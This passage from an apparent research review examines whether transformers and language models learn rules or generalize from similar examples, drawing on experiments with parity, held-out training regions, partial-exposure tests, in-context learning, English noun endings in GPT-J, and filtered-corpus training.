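Indirect evidence also matters when models learn a language. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small language models on Wikipedia and tested them on 15 points of grammar. For each one, they filtered out the sentences that contained the construction. From the rest, they used an estimate that doesn't require retraining to pick the 60,000 sentences with the most influence on the model's grammatical preferences, and they trained new models without them. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage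 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. A corpus can thus contain a lot of evidence about a construction in sentences that do not use it, so searching for the construction is not enough to show that a case is new to a model.

### Left-out pairs of operators

The second experiment in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* is closer to normal language model training, because the network generates its answer one token at a time. It receives a calculation with two missing operators, identifies them, and applies the second one to a new number. An equivalent problem in ordinary arithmetic would give (7 ∘ 2) ∘ 3 = 15, where the operators are minus and times, and then require calculating (7 − 2) × 4. The actual task used seven operations on binary numbers, such as XOR and shifting every digit left by one place. These make 49 ordered pairs,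 and training left out one pair at a time.

Across all 49 choices of the missing pair, the network averaged 41.8% on that pair, compared with 88% to 94% on pairs from training. The best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%, and a nearest-neighbour method scored zero. Writing out the intermediate results helped a great deal. For XOR followed by OR, the network scored 73.2% when it wrote them out and 29.1% when it gave only the names of the operators.

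This experiment is weaker evidence than the one with parity. No proof shows that predicting from similar examples must fail here. Every operator still occurs in both positions in training, so no unit rule is missing, and the network only has to combine familiar steps in a new way, as in the earlier experiments on coverage. The training data were sufficient for this, since a program that estimated each operator's table from them and then tried every pair scored at least 99% on the seven pairs for which the paper gives its results.

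Together, the experiments refute the claim that transformers can only predict by similarity to their training examples. Small networks and artificial tasks are enough to refute it because it is a claim about what the architecture can do. As the paper acknowledges, it remains open whether large language models learn the same way from ordinary text. Text contains many more indirect clues than an automaton, but they are less reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites related evidence from Treutlein and colleagues, who found in 2024 that large language models can infer the value of a hidden variable from evidence scattered across their training data. But those data, unlike the parity data, don't guarantee that similar examples point to the wrong answer.

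### When the training data fit more than one rule

Without the later rows, two rules would fit the automaton's training data equally well. The same can happen whenever an experimenter removes a region of inputs from the training data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this situation in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. In the setting they call generalization on the unseen, a model learns to fit every input outside some region, and they measure its error inside that region.

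They write each bit as 1 or −1, which turns parity into multiplication. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₁ is always 1 in training:

| x₁ | x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | Alternative x₂ | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | No |

The rule "copy x₂" fits the training data perfectly but is wrong on every input outside it. Many other rules fit the training data too. Since 1 − x₁ is zero throughout training, one can multiply it by any function and add the result to the target without changing the fit. Copying x₂ is a sensible choice for a learner, and most people would probably do the same.

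Abbe and colleagues found that, among all the functions that fit the training data, several kinds of network tend to learn the one with the least weight on high-degree terms, a tendency called the minimum-degree bias. A function's degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms, so x₁x₂ has degree 2 and x₂ has degree 1. Abbe and colleagues prove the bias for some simple models, including certain linear networks and random-features models, in which only the last layer learns. Their evidence for transformers is experimental. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, notes the lack of a proof for transformers and proves a related result, that transformers can generalize well on low-degree functions, but only for an idealized learner.

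In one experiment, a transformer received 15 bits and had to learn x₁x₂, the parity of the first two, from training data in which x₁ and x₂ were never both −1. The data also gave no indirect evidence about that combination. The transformer learned something very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct on the other three combinations but gives −3 on the missing one, where the right answer is 1.

A vote or a weighted average of training answers would also be wrong here, but it could never go below −1. An answer near −3 therefore means that the network extended a formula beyond its data. This doesn't exclude every kind of similarity, because random-features models learn the same formula, and they approximate kernel methods, which count as similarity-based in the proofs about parity. In this case, "it followed a simpler rule" and "it generalized by similarity" can describe the same behaviour.

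Another experiment is closer to three-bit parity with 111 held out. Each input was 15 bits arranged in a ring, and the target was the sum of the products of every three adjacent bits. The researchers removed all inputs in which the first three bits were all −1. The transformer replaced the product of those three bits with a lower-degree formula that fitted the remaining data, whereas a person who saw the other 14 products in full would probably guess that the fifteenth worked the same way.

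### Limits of the minimum-degree bias

The bias is weaker in some transformers. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, while the main experiments used attention in both directions. When Abbe and colleagues switched to causal attention and removed the network's information about positions, the strength of the bias depended on where the relevant bits were. With x₁ frozen at 1 and the two relevant bits at the start, the network learned roughly 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂. When x₁ is −1, this equals −0.1x₂, which is close to zero and barely favors either rule. For most other positions, the bias remained strong. The bias also nearly disappeared for four-bit parity with a frozen bit when the input contained no irrelevant bits.

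Inputs with more than two values can break the pattern altogether. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, let each variable be −1, 0 or 1. The target was again x₁x₂, and at least one of the two was always 1 in training. The lowest-degree function that fits is x₁ + x₂ − 1, as before. Their transformer instead approached a function of degree 4:

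$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[x_1x_2(1 + x_1x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1^2 + x_2^2)\right]$$

Despite its complicated form, this function equals the smaller of the two numbers for all nine combinations of values. When one number is 1, the smaller number and the product are the same, so the rule "take the smaller number" fits the training data. For two −1s, however, it gives −1, whereas multiplication gives 1. The network had evidently found a simple rule, but degree was the wrong measure of its simplicity. The outcome also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate ten times lower, the network had not settled on any function after six million steps. Pushkin and colleagues proved, however, that the bias returns for random-features models if the values are complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle.

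### The network's bias decides which rule it learns

If the data fit several rules, changing the network should change which rule it learns. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making Transformers Logical*, using two-bit parity with one combination withheld from training. An ordinary transformer scored 100% on the combinations it had seen and zero on the withheld one in all five runs. They then added an adjustable mask to its attention, with starting values that encouraged the two relevant bits to interact. The new network scored 100% on both the seen and withheld combinations. A mask with random starting values made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from the extra weights.

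Both networks had the same evidence, none of which favoured parity. The second network succeeded because the researchers already knew which bits belonged together and built this into the mask, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore do not show that the second network reasoned better, or that the ordinary transformer could not follow a rule.

The same problem can arise when models write out their reasoning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that see all of their earlier working with models that solve each subtask separately. The models that saw all of their earlier working could learn a shortcut based on text outside the current subtask, and failed when that text changed. They could also have represented the correct rule, but the shortcut was simpler.

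A failure in a removed region can therefore mean that the model learned a different rule from the one the experimenter intended. To check this, the experimenter has to look at the wrong answers as well as the accuracy. A model with a definite alternative rule should give the same wrong answer each time it gets the same question, and one formula should fit its answers both inside and outside the region. Hu and colleagues could have checked this for GPT-2, but their maps show only how many of the ten answers to each sum were correct.

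It also helps to confirm that the model can learn the task from complete data, as Hu and colleagues did with their random split. This matters especially for parity, which transformers fail to learn for long strings even with no region removed. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to parity's sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely does not compute a function that sensitive, so training starts far from the right rule.

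## Tests with conflicting features, in training and in the prompt

In the parity test, all the nearest examples give the wrong answer. Dasgupta and colleagues designed a test, called partial exposure, in which the nearest examples have conflicting labels. Suppose a learner has to label coloured shapes with two made-up words. Every green object is a "dax", every purple object is a "fep", and shape makes no difference. The learner trains on green diamonds, purple diamonds and purple circles, then has to label a green circle, the one combination it has never seen.

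A learner that has picked up the colour rule will answer "dax". A learner that goes by overall similarity should say "dax" about half the time, because a green circle has the colour of one dax and the shape of one fep.

The learner might also just find shapes easier to pick up than colours. To separate this preference from a reliance on similarity, Dasgupta and colleagues train fresh copies of the learner under three conditions and ask each copy about the green circle:

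| Condition | Training examples | Answer by sparse rule | Answer by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Depends on the feature chosen | Undecided |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner prefers. The two biases are then

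$$\text{FLB} = \text{acc}_{\text{CC}} - 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{EvR} = \text{acc}_{\text{ZS}} - \text{acc}_{\text{PE}}$$

where each accuracy is for the withheld combination. The feature-level bias (FLB) is zero if the learner has no preference. The exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) is zero for a learner that follows the colour rule, since purple circles don't change that rule, and positive for a learner that they throw off.

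A learner could also adopt the rule that a dax must be both green and a diamond. This rule fits all the training examples in the partial-exposure condition and classifies the green circle as a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues place learners on a scale by the number of features used, so they would count this learner as exemplar-based, even though it can apply its rule without comparing anything with stored examples. A high EvR therefore shows that a learner uses more features than it needs, but not how it uses them.

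### Reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked their measure on points in a plane, using simple models whose methods they knew. EvR was zero for a linear classifier, which can't use the irrelevant feature here, and high for a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training points. Small neural networks fell in between, and wider ones were more exemplar-based.

They then trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews of each kind. The network scored 84% on the withheld combination in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% with partial exposure, for an EvR of 0.54. But a network that judged purely by similarity, with no preferred feature, would have scored about 50%, so similarity alone can't explain the 30.1%.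 The cue-conflict score of 19.7% shows that "film" was also easier for the network to learn than sentiment. A network that relied on "film" alone would have scored 75% on reviews like those in its training set, and the researchers discarded networks that scored below 80%, so this one was not relying on that word alone.

The experiments on photographs of faces deal with this problem better. Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks of many sizes on six pairs of features, such as an open mouth and lipstick. Accuracy was generally lower with partial exposure than in the zero-shot condition, and their analysis predicted a drop even for features that were equally easy to learn. For example, one network that had to tell men from women recognized 75.1% of blond men as men when its training data included no blond people, but only 60.2% when blond women were added.

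Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between the two features, so the drop might only reflect the networks' sensitivity to correlations. Dasgupta and colleagues tried other mixtures of training examples with the same correlation and found that the drop largely disappeared. They conclude that EvR measures something other than this sensitivity. But the control is weak, because with equal numbers of each label, every other mixture with that correlation contains some examples of the combination that partial exposure withholds. In the mixture they used for faces, that combination made up an eighth of the training data.

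### Transformers that learn from weights or from the prompt

A transformer can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used partial exposure to compare in-context learning with learning through changes to the weights. They trained small transformers on lists of 64 numbers. Each half of a list served as one feature, so that neither feature was easier to learn. Every input contained 12 labelled examples followed by a query.

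In the test of learning in the weights, the labels stayed fixed throughout training and the examples in the prompt were irrelevant. The network gave the rule's answer every time on the withheld combination, in all ten training runs.

To test learning from the prompt, the researchers changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so the network had to infer them from the examples. Each training prompt contained three kinds of stimulus, with four examples of each, and the query was always one of those kinds. Given a partial-exposure prompt, the network chose the two competing labels equally often, as expected of a learner that relies on similarity. The prompt also included a third label to show that the network wasn't choosing at random.

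Chan and colleagues argue that this training favoured neither rules nor exemplars, since either would solve the training task. But the network could always find a matching example and copy its label, so it never had to work out which feature mattered. The partial-exposure prompt was the first without a matching example. The experiment therefore shows what a transformer does after learning to match and copy, which may differ from what it does after other kinds of training.

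Their next experiment supports this reading. They trained a transformer on partial-exposure prompts in which the rule's answer was always correct, and it then gave the rule's answer on new prompts too. Because it had been trained on this kind of question, the result shows that transformers can learn to use rules from a prompt, but not that they do so by default.

The result for weights also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that standard networks are exemplar-based, because those networks had learned in their weights too. The transformer design may explain the difference, but Chan and colleagues also used much cleaner stimuli than film reviews or photographs. Training an LSTM on the same lists of numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

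### Red squares and blue triangles

Chan and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, using words for colours and shapes and nonsense words as labels. The query in these examples is always a blue triangle:

| Version | Examples in the prompt | Answer by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Red triangle (hib), blue square (fep) | None |
| Colour decides | The same, plus red square (hib) | Fep |
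| Shape decides | The same, plus red square (fep) | Hib |

The red square has neither the colour nor the shape of the blue triangle. A model that relies only on similarity should therefore answer as it did in the control. Any shift towards the rule's answer suggests that the model has inferred which feature matters. The control also accounts for the model's existing preference for colour.

A model with 70 billion weights shifted towards the rule's answer in both versions. The shift was smaller in a model with 7 billion weights and almost absent in one with 1 billion. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains many rule-like patterns, which only larger models learn well enough to use in a new prompt. Enlarging their small transformers had no such effect, so size alone doesn't seem enough.

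The rule's answer in these prompts was also the less frequent label. A model that tended to use the two labels equally often would look rule-based, while one that preferred the more common label would look less rule-based than it was. For the small transformers, the researchers balanced the labels and checked that the results were the same without balancing, but they do not report this check for the language models. They also did not test what the language models had learned in their weights, which would have required controlling the pretraining data.

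### Why this does not contradict the holes in arithmetic

The small transformers of Chan and colleagues followed a rule when they answered from their weights. GPT-2 also answered from its weights, but it failed on sums in the middle of the square removed from its training data. These results are compatible because the tasks are so different. The small transformers only had to ignore one of two features, while addition requires using both numbers.

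The withheld cases were also far from the training data in different senses. A green circle differs from a green diamond only in shape, and their shared color determines the answer. The sum 50 + 50 shares a number with 50 + 39, one of its nearest training sums, but the other numbers, 50 and 39, are far apart, and the shared 50 doesn't determine the answer.

The definitions also differ. Chan and colleagues call a learner rule-based if it uses as few features as possible, while Hu and colleagues test whether it still answers correctly when similar examples are left out of training. A perfect column adder is rule-based for Hu and colleagues, but it uses every digit of both numbers, so it would be at the exemplar end of a scale that counts features. The transformer that ignored the irrelevant feature passed one removal test, since it had never seen the withheld combination.

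### Masking examples in a prompt

Removing an example from a prompt is much easier than removing it from the training data, because it doesn't require retraining the model. Hu and colleagues removed examples from prompts to find out which ones GPT-3.5 relied on when adding three-digit numbers in base 9.

For each sum, they wrote a prompt with ten worked examples. Five were random, and the other five were similar to the test sum, differing from it in one digit. They then masked every possible combination of examples within one group, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 maskings, and measured how accurate the model remained. The contribution of example i is

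$$c_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{1}\{i \in m\}\,\frac{\text{acc}_m - \text{acc}_{\text{orig}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{icl}} - \text{acc}_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here acc_orig is the accuracy without examples, acc_icl the accuracy with all ten, and acc_m the accuracy with combination m. The sum covers the N_i = 16 combinations that include example i. If accuracy is 10% without examples, 100% with all ten and 55% with some combination, that combination keeps half of the improvement and adds 0.5 to the sum.

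Hu and colleagues describe m as the set of masked examples. With that definition, the formula would give a high score to an example that the model can do without, although the score is meant to measure how much an example contributes. They presumably meant m to be the set of examples that remain visible. The numbers 31 and 16 are the same either way.

Even on that reading, the score does not isolate the effect of a single example. Suppose one example in a group restores full accuracy by itself and the other four are useless. Each useless example still scores 0.5, because 8 of its 16 combinations also contain the useful one. Subtracting the average for combinations without the example being scored would correct this. The scores are better suited to comparing the two groups, which is how Hu and colleagues use them.

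The similar examples contributed more than the random ones for all 14 test sums (p < 0.001). Hu and colleagues conclude that the model finds shortcuts in similar cases instead of inferring the task's rules. They expect this mainly on unfamiliar tasks, because on familiar ones even dissimilar examples can activate what a model has already learned.

Hu and colleagues chose the 14 sums by first finding sums that GPT-3.5 got right less than 20% of the time without examples, then keeping those for which the ten examples improved accuracy by more than 80%. Such large improvements make the contributions easier to measure. But this selection leaves out every sum for which the examples helped only a little, and the researchers do not say how many sums they tried. The result therefore describes how GPT-3.5 used examples when they helped a great deal, but can't show how often it adds this way.

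The similar examples also contained more of the column steps the model needed. Changing one digit of a three-digit sum leaves the digits in the other two columns unchanged, and each example wrote out its steps. A random example has only a 1 in 81 chance of matching a given column. A model that could add by columns but was unreliable at single-digit base-9 addition would therefore also benefit more from the similar examples. An experiment could separate the two explanations by spreading the same column steps over sums that are otherwise very different from the test sum.

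### Close and distant examples

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, varied the examples without selecting test items by how much the examples helped. Each prompt showed lists of numbers before and after some transformation, such as replacing the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third. The model had to transform a new list. The researchers called an example close if every number in it was within 1 of the number in the same position in the new list, and distant if every number was further away. These are GPT-4o's results on lists of five numbers:

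| Examples in the prompt | 3 examples | 5 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All close | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| Random | 52% | 66% | 76% |
| All distant | 46% | 49% | 61% |

Close examples clearly helped, and the pattern was similar for other tasks and models. However, GPT-4o still solved about half of the problems when all five examples were distant, and more with eight.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule. With five examples of three-number lists, GPT-4o gave the right rule for 41% of the problems but transformed the new list correctly for 68%. They conclude that language models are poor rule-based reasoners, although a model might be able to apply a rule it can't state.

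One of their own checks suggests that GPT-4o combined several examples, as it would have to do to find a rule, rather than relying only on the nearest one. They gave it three examples and altered one so that it broke the rule. Accuracy on new lists fell from 66% to 15%. If GPT-4o had relied only on the nearest example, accuracy should have fallen only to around 44%, because the altered example would have been the nearest in about a third of the prompts.

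### Does the prompt always favour cases?

Small transformers have shown a similar contrast between weights and prompts on another task. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, ranked seven images from A to G and trained transformers only on neighbouring pairs, such as A above B and B above C. When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the network learned it in its weights and could also compare images further apart. When the ranking changed with every prompt, the network learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. It failed on new pairs, except those that included the top or bottom image. Memorizing the neighbouring pairs would have been enough in both cases, so the training did not require the better generalization from weights.

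The contrast disappeared when Geerts and colleagues first trained a transformer to fit linear functions to examples in its prompt. The model could then rank distant pairs without any training on rankings. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that models trained with similar examples in their prompts copied labels blindly more often than models trained with a mixture of similar and random ones. Reliance on cases in the prompt therefore seems to depend heavily on a model's training. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that its networks fell back on memorization regardless of how they received information in context, but presents this as support for the bias found by Chan and colleagues rather than as an independent discovery.

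In large pretrained models, the contrast can reverse. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either through fine-tuning or in its prompt. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, the model almost never picked the right name for a description. With the whole dataset in its prompt, it almost always did. Prompting also worked better than fine-tuning for drawing conclusions from pairs of statements, though it helped little when the data gave only one fact about a category.

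These results come from one model and concern reversing and combining facts, which partial exposure doesn't test. But they rule out a general law that transformers use rules from their weights and cases from their prompts. Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed or closed the gap by having the model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, asked language models to learn the meaning of invented words such as "wudsy" from labelled sets of objects. Some meanings depended on the rest of the set, such as "the only medium-sized object". The same object can be wudsy in one set but not in another, so its similarity to earlier objects doesn't reliably predict its label. The language models matched people's answers at least as well as Bayesian models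 that build rules from logical operators. Those Bayesian models had far outperformed similarity-based models on this task. The match makes it unlikely that the language models only compared single objects, but it doesn't show that they used the same rules as people. Loo and colleagues also found that the language models and the Bayesian models made different predictions about which rules a learner infers.

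## Word formation and grammar as test cases

English adjectives ending in *-ish* form nouns with *-ness*, as in *selfishness*. Someone who has learned this as a rule will turn the invented adjective *friquish* into *friquishness*, and so will someone who copies similar adjectives, because *selfish*, *foolish* and others like them all take *-ness*. Where grammar is regular, rules and cases predict the same forms, so researchers can't tell from a model's correct answers which one it relies on.

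Most earlier studies of rules in language models looked at regular grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) instead examines adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous*, which sometimes form nouns with *-ity* (*sensitivity*, *curiosity*) and sometimes with *-ness* (*attractiveness*, *nervousness*). A rule learner and an exemplar model often predict different endings for new adjectives of this kind, so the researchers could test which one a language model resembles.

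### A rule learner and an exemplar model

They chose GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, because its training corpus, the Pile, is public. From the Pile they collected adjectives in *-able*, *-ish*, *-ive* and *-ous* together with their nouns in *-ity* or *-ness*, and fitted a rule learner and an exemplar model to these pairs. They then generated 50 new adjectives for each ending and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occur in the Pile. They measured which noun GPT-J preferred by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two forms, averaging the results over 12 prompts.

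The rule learner, called the Minimal Generalization Learner, starts from pairs such as *sensitive* and *sensitivity* and merges similar pairs into more general rules, such as "add *-ity* after *-tive*". A rule's reliability is the share of matching words that it gets right, adjusted downwards if few words match. The learner applies the most reliable rule that fits a new adjective.

The exemplar model is the Generalized Context Model, which comes from the psychology of categories. It stores all the pairs and forms no rules. In its standard form, the probability of *-ness* for a new adjective i is

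$$P(\text{-ness} \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{ness}} N_j\, e^{-d_{ij}/s}}{\sum_{j \in \text{ness}} N_j\, e^{-d_{ij}/s} + \sum_{j \in \text{ity}} N_j\, e^{-d_{ij}/s}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the difference in sound between the new adjective and a stored one, s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and $N_j$ is the weight of the stored pair. The researchers tried two kinds of weight. Either every noun counted once, or it counted as many times as it occurs in the Pile. Linguists call this the difference between types and tokens, where a token is one use of a word and not a piece of text as in a language model. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the rule learner in both ways too.

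### Which noun goes with *pepulative*?

For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule learner's most reliable matching rule adds *-ity* after *-tive*, so the learner predicts *pepulativity* whichever way the nouns are counted.

The exemplar model's prediction for *pepulative* depends on whether it counts each noun once or counts every occurrence. Among the nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 end in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*, so the model favours *-ity* if each noun counts once. But one of the closest neighbours is *manipulative*, and the Pile contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26 times. *Manipulative* therefore adds equally to both sides when each noun counts once, but adds almost 60 times as much to the *-ness* side when every occurrence counts. The model then predicts *pepulativeness*, which GPT-J also preferred.

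These are the shares of invented adjectives for which each model made the same choice as GPT-J:

| Ending | Nouns in *-ity* / *-ness* in the Pile | Rule learner, types | Rule learner, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
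| *-ous* | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For *-able* and *-ish*, all four versions always chose the regular ending, so their scores are identical. For *-ive* and *-ous*, the exemplar model that counts tokens came closest to GPT-J. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that analogy best explains how GPT-J handles variable endings, and that its choices can't all come from rules.

### How much the comparison can show

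The exemplar model leads the best rule learner by 2.6 percentage points for *-ive* and 4.6 points for *-ous*. With 50 adjectives per ending, that is a difference of one or two words. For *-ive*, the lead over the rule learner that counts tokens isn't statistically significant. The exemplar model still disagreed with GPT-J on about three adjectives in ten, so both models leave most of the remaining behavior unexplained.

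The exemplar model's lead also depends on counting every occurrence of a noun (its tokens). When each noun counts once, the rule learner matches GPT-J better on both variable endings. The table is therefore weaker evidence for exemplars over rules in general than for the narrower claim that GPT-J's choices reflect how often it has seen particular similar words.

In a 2024 preprint of the same study, Hofmann and colleagues also compare their models with GPT-4. The exemplar model that counts tokens again came first. On *-ous*, it matched GPT-4 80% of the time, against 76% for the best rule learner. On *-ive*, the figures were 50% and 48%, no better than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had to use models fitted to the Pile because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data.

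A better rule learner might well close gaps of this size. The Minimal Generalization Learner uses only its single most reliable rule. A version that combined several rules, or preferred narrow rules to broad ones, could have a rule for adjectives in *-pulative* and choose *pepulativeness* too. But that rule would rest on little more than *manipulative*, and a system full of such rules would be close to what Hahn and Chater call a memory bank, which would make it more like the exemplar model. The exemplar model could improve as well, since it compares only the sounds of words and not their meanings.

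### Do frequent words rule out a rule?

GPT-J might still use rules for regular endings and analogy for the rest, as some linguists believe people do. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues looked at real adjectives, this time with ten endings, for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the gap in log probability between the noun that occurs and the one that doesn't. They argue that if a rule produces all the nouns in *-ishness*, GPT-J's confidence should not depend on how often each noun appears in the Pile.

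For every ending and every prompt, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur more than 100 times than about nouns that occur at most ten times. The difference was larger for endings whose nouns are more mixed, and the degree of mixing accounted for 75% of the variation. The researchers conclude that "none of the adjective classes are handled by rule", and that regular behaviour is just the end of a scale where all the neighbours follow the same pattern.

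This argument assumes that someone who has a rule doesn't also store its results. Some theories of human language assume this, but there is little reason to assume it of a language model, because training rewards the model for predicting common words well whether or not it could build them by rule. A person who can add may also know by heart that 25 + 25 is 50. The frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J remembers individual nouns, but much weaker evidence about how it forms new ones. For invented adjectives in *-ish*, GPT-J chose *-ness* in all but two of 600 trials. A mixture of memory and graded rules would also produce the pattern across endings, because memory adds little where a rule is already reliable.

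To test for case-based reasoning as Hu and colleagues define it, researchers would need a different experiment. They would have to remove *manipulativeness* and similar nouns from the corpus, retrain the model, and see whether it now prefers *pepulativity*.

### People count words, GPT-J counts occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two nouns for the invented adjectives. The exemplar model that counts each noun once matched the majority choice most often, for 76% of adjectives in *-ive* and 64% of those in *-ous*. GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 for only 44% and 40%. The researchers' explanation is that people generalize from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while language models are influenced by how often each word occurs. These counts can favor different endings. The Pile contains more different nouns in *-ousness*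 than in *-osity*, but the nouns in *-osity* occur more often in total.

However, the human answers are an unreliable standard. Eleven people judged each adjective, and Hofmann and colleagues report agreement of only 0.10 for *-ive* and 0.05 for *-ous*, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Eleven other people might have produced a different majority for many of the words.

A further test used real but rare words. People find a word like *precancellation* more familiar than its frequency would suggest because they recognize its parts, but GPT-J showed no such effect. However, the researchers measured familiarity in GPT-J by the probability it assigned to a word, and in any good model of text that probability should follow the word's frequency. People might answer more like GPT-J if they were asked how often a word occurs instead of how familiar it feels.

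Researchers have since used invented words to test models across languages. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2026) finds that a language's number of speakers predicts accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar does. Languages with more speakers usually have more text online, so the result suggests that the amount of data matters more than the complexity of the rules. Case-based and rule-based learners both benefit from more data, so the result doesn't favour either.

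### Training without "a beautiful five days"

Researchers can remove a construction from a corpus and retrain, much as Hu and colleagues removed a square block of addition problems. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which *a* comes before a plural noun. They trained small transformers from scratch on a corpus of 100 million words, about as much language as a child might encounter. They found 2,448 instances of the construction, in about 0.02% of the utterances, removed them, and repeated other text to keep the total amount the same.

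The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. The model had to prefer each one to four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". To keep common words from dominating, Misra and Mahowald scored each phrase C by

$$\text{SLOR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{prefix})}{p_u(C)}$$

where |C| is the length of the phrase, $p_m$ is the probability from the language model, and $p_u$ is the probability from word frequencies alone.

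Models trained on the full corpus got 70% of the items right, and models that had never seen the construction got 47%. Both scores are well above chance. If the five phrases' scores were in random order, the correct phrase would come first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, but that figure treats the four comparisons as independent, when all four involve the same correct phrase. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored zero.

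The researchers also replaced the construction in the training corpus with scrambled versions. Models trained on phrases like "five beautiful a days" scored 37% on a matching test of that order, but 43% on the real construction, which they had never seen. So something else in English must support the real word order. A few real instances may have escaped the search, but when the researchers left 300 scrambled phrases in the corpus to simulate this, the results hardly changed.

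To find the source of this support, Misra and Mahowald removed related patterns along with the construction itself and measured the average score of the correct phrases:

| Also removed | Example | Instances | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same phrase with *the* or a similar word | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
| *A few*, *a couple*, *a dozen* with plural nouns | a few plums | 55,373 | Large |
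| All plural measures treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough phrases to make numerals follow *a* or *an* as often as adjectives do | – | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text | – | 571,874 | Smaller |

The pattern that looks most like the missing one had almost no effect. The models seem to have relied more on phrases such as "a few days", which show that *a* can go with a plural noun. They also used the simpler regularity that adjectives follow *a* or *an* about 15 times as often as numerals do, which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". When the construction stayed in the corpus, removing the related patterns mattered less. Examples with more varied words helped more than the same number of repetitive ones, except where only the numerals varied.

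The experiment doesn't show that the models learned the 47% by rule and the lost 23 points from cases. Phrases like "a few days" are also similar examples, though less similar ones, and removing them lowered accuracy. But a learner may also need these phrases to discover that English can treat a number of days as one unit. Removing them would then take away part of the rule, just as removing the square took away column steps in addition. The experiment does establish that the models did not need a single clear instance of the construction to prefer it to its corrupted versions almost half the time.

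### Filtering out whole grammatical patterns

Filtered-corpus training extends this method to common patterns. The experimenter removes the sentences that contain a pattern, trains a new model on the rest, and tests it on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. In a chapter of *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) tried this with LSTMs and transformers and found that the filtering had little effect on most judgements.

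One filter removes sentences like "The sister of the boys is here" from the training data. In these sentences, a plural noun stands between a singular subject and its verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, as in the common phrase "the boys are", would get them wrong. If a model trained without such sentences still handles them well, that is better evidence of general grammatical knowledge than good performance on simple sentences.

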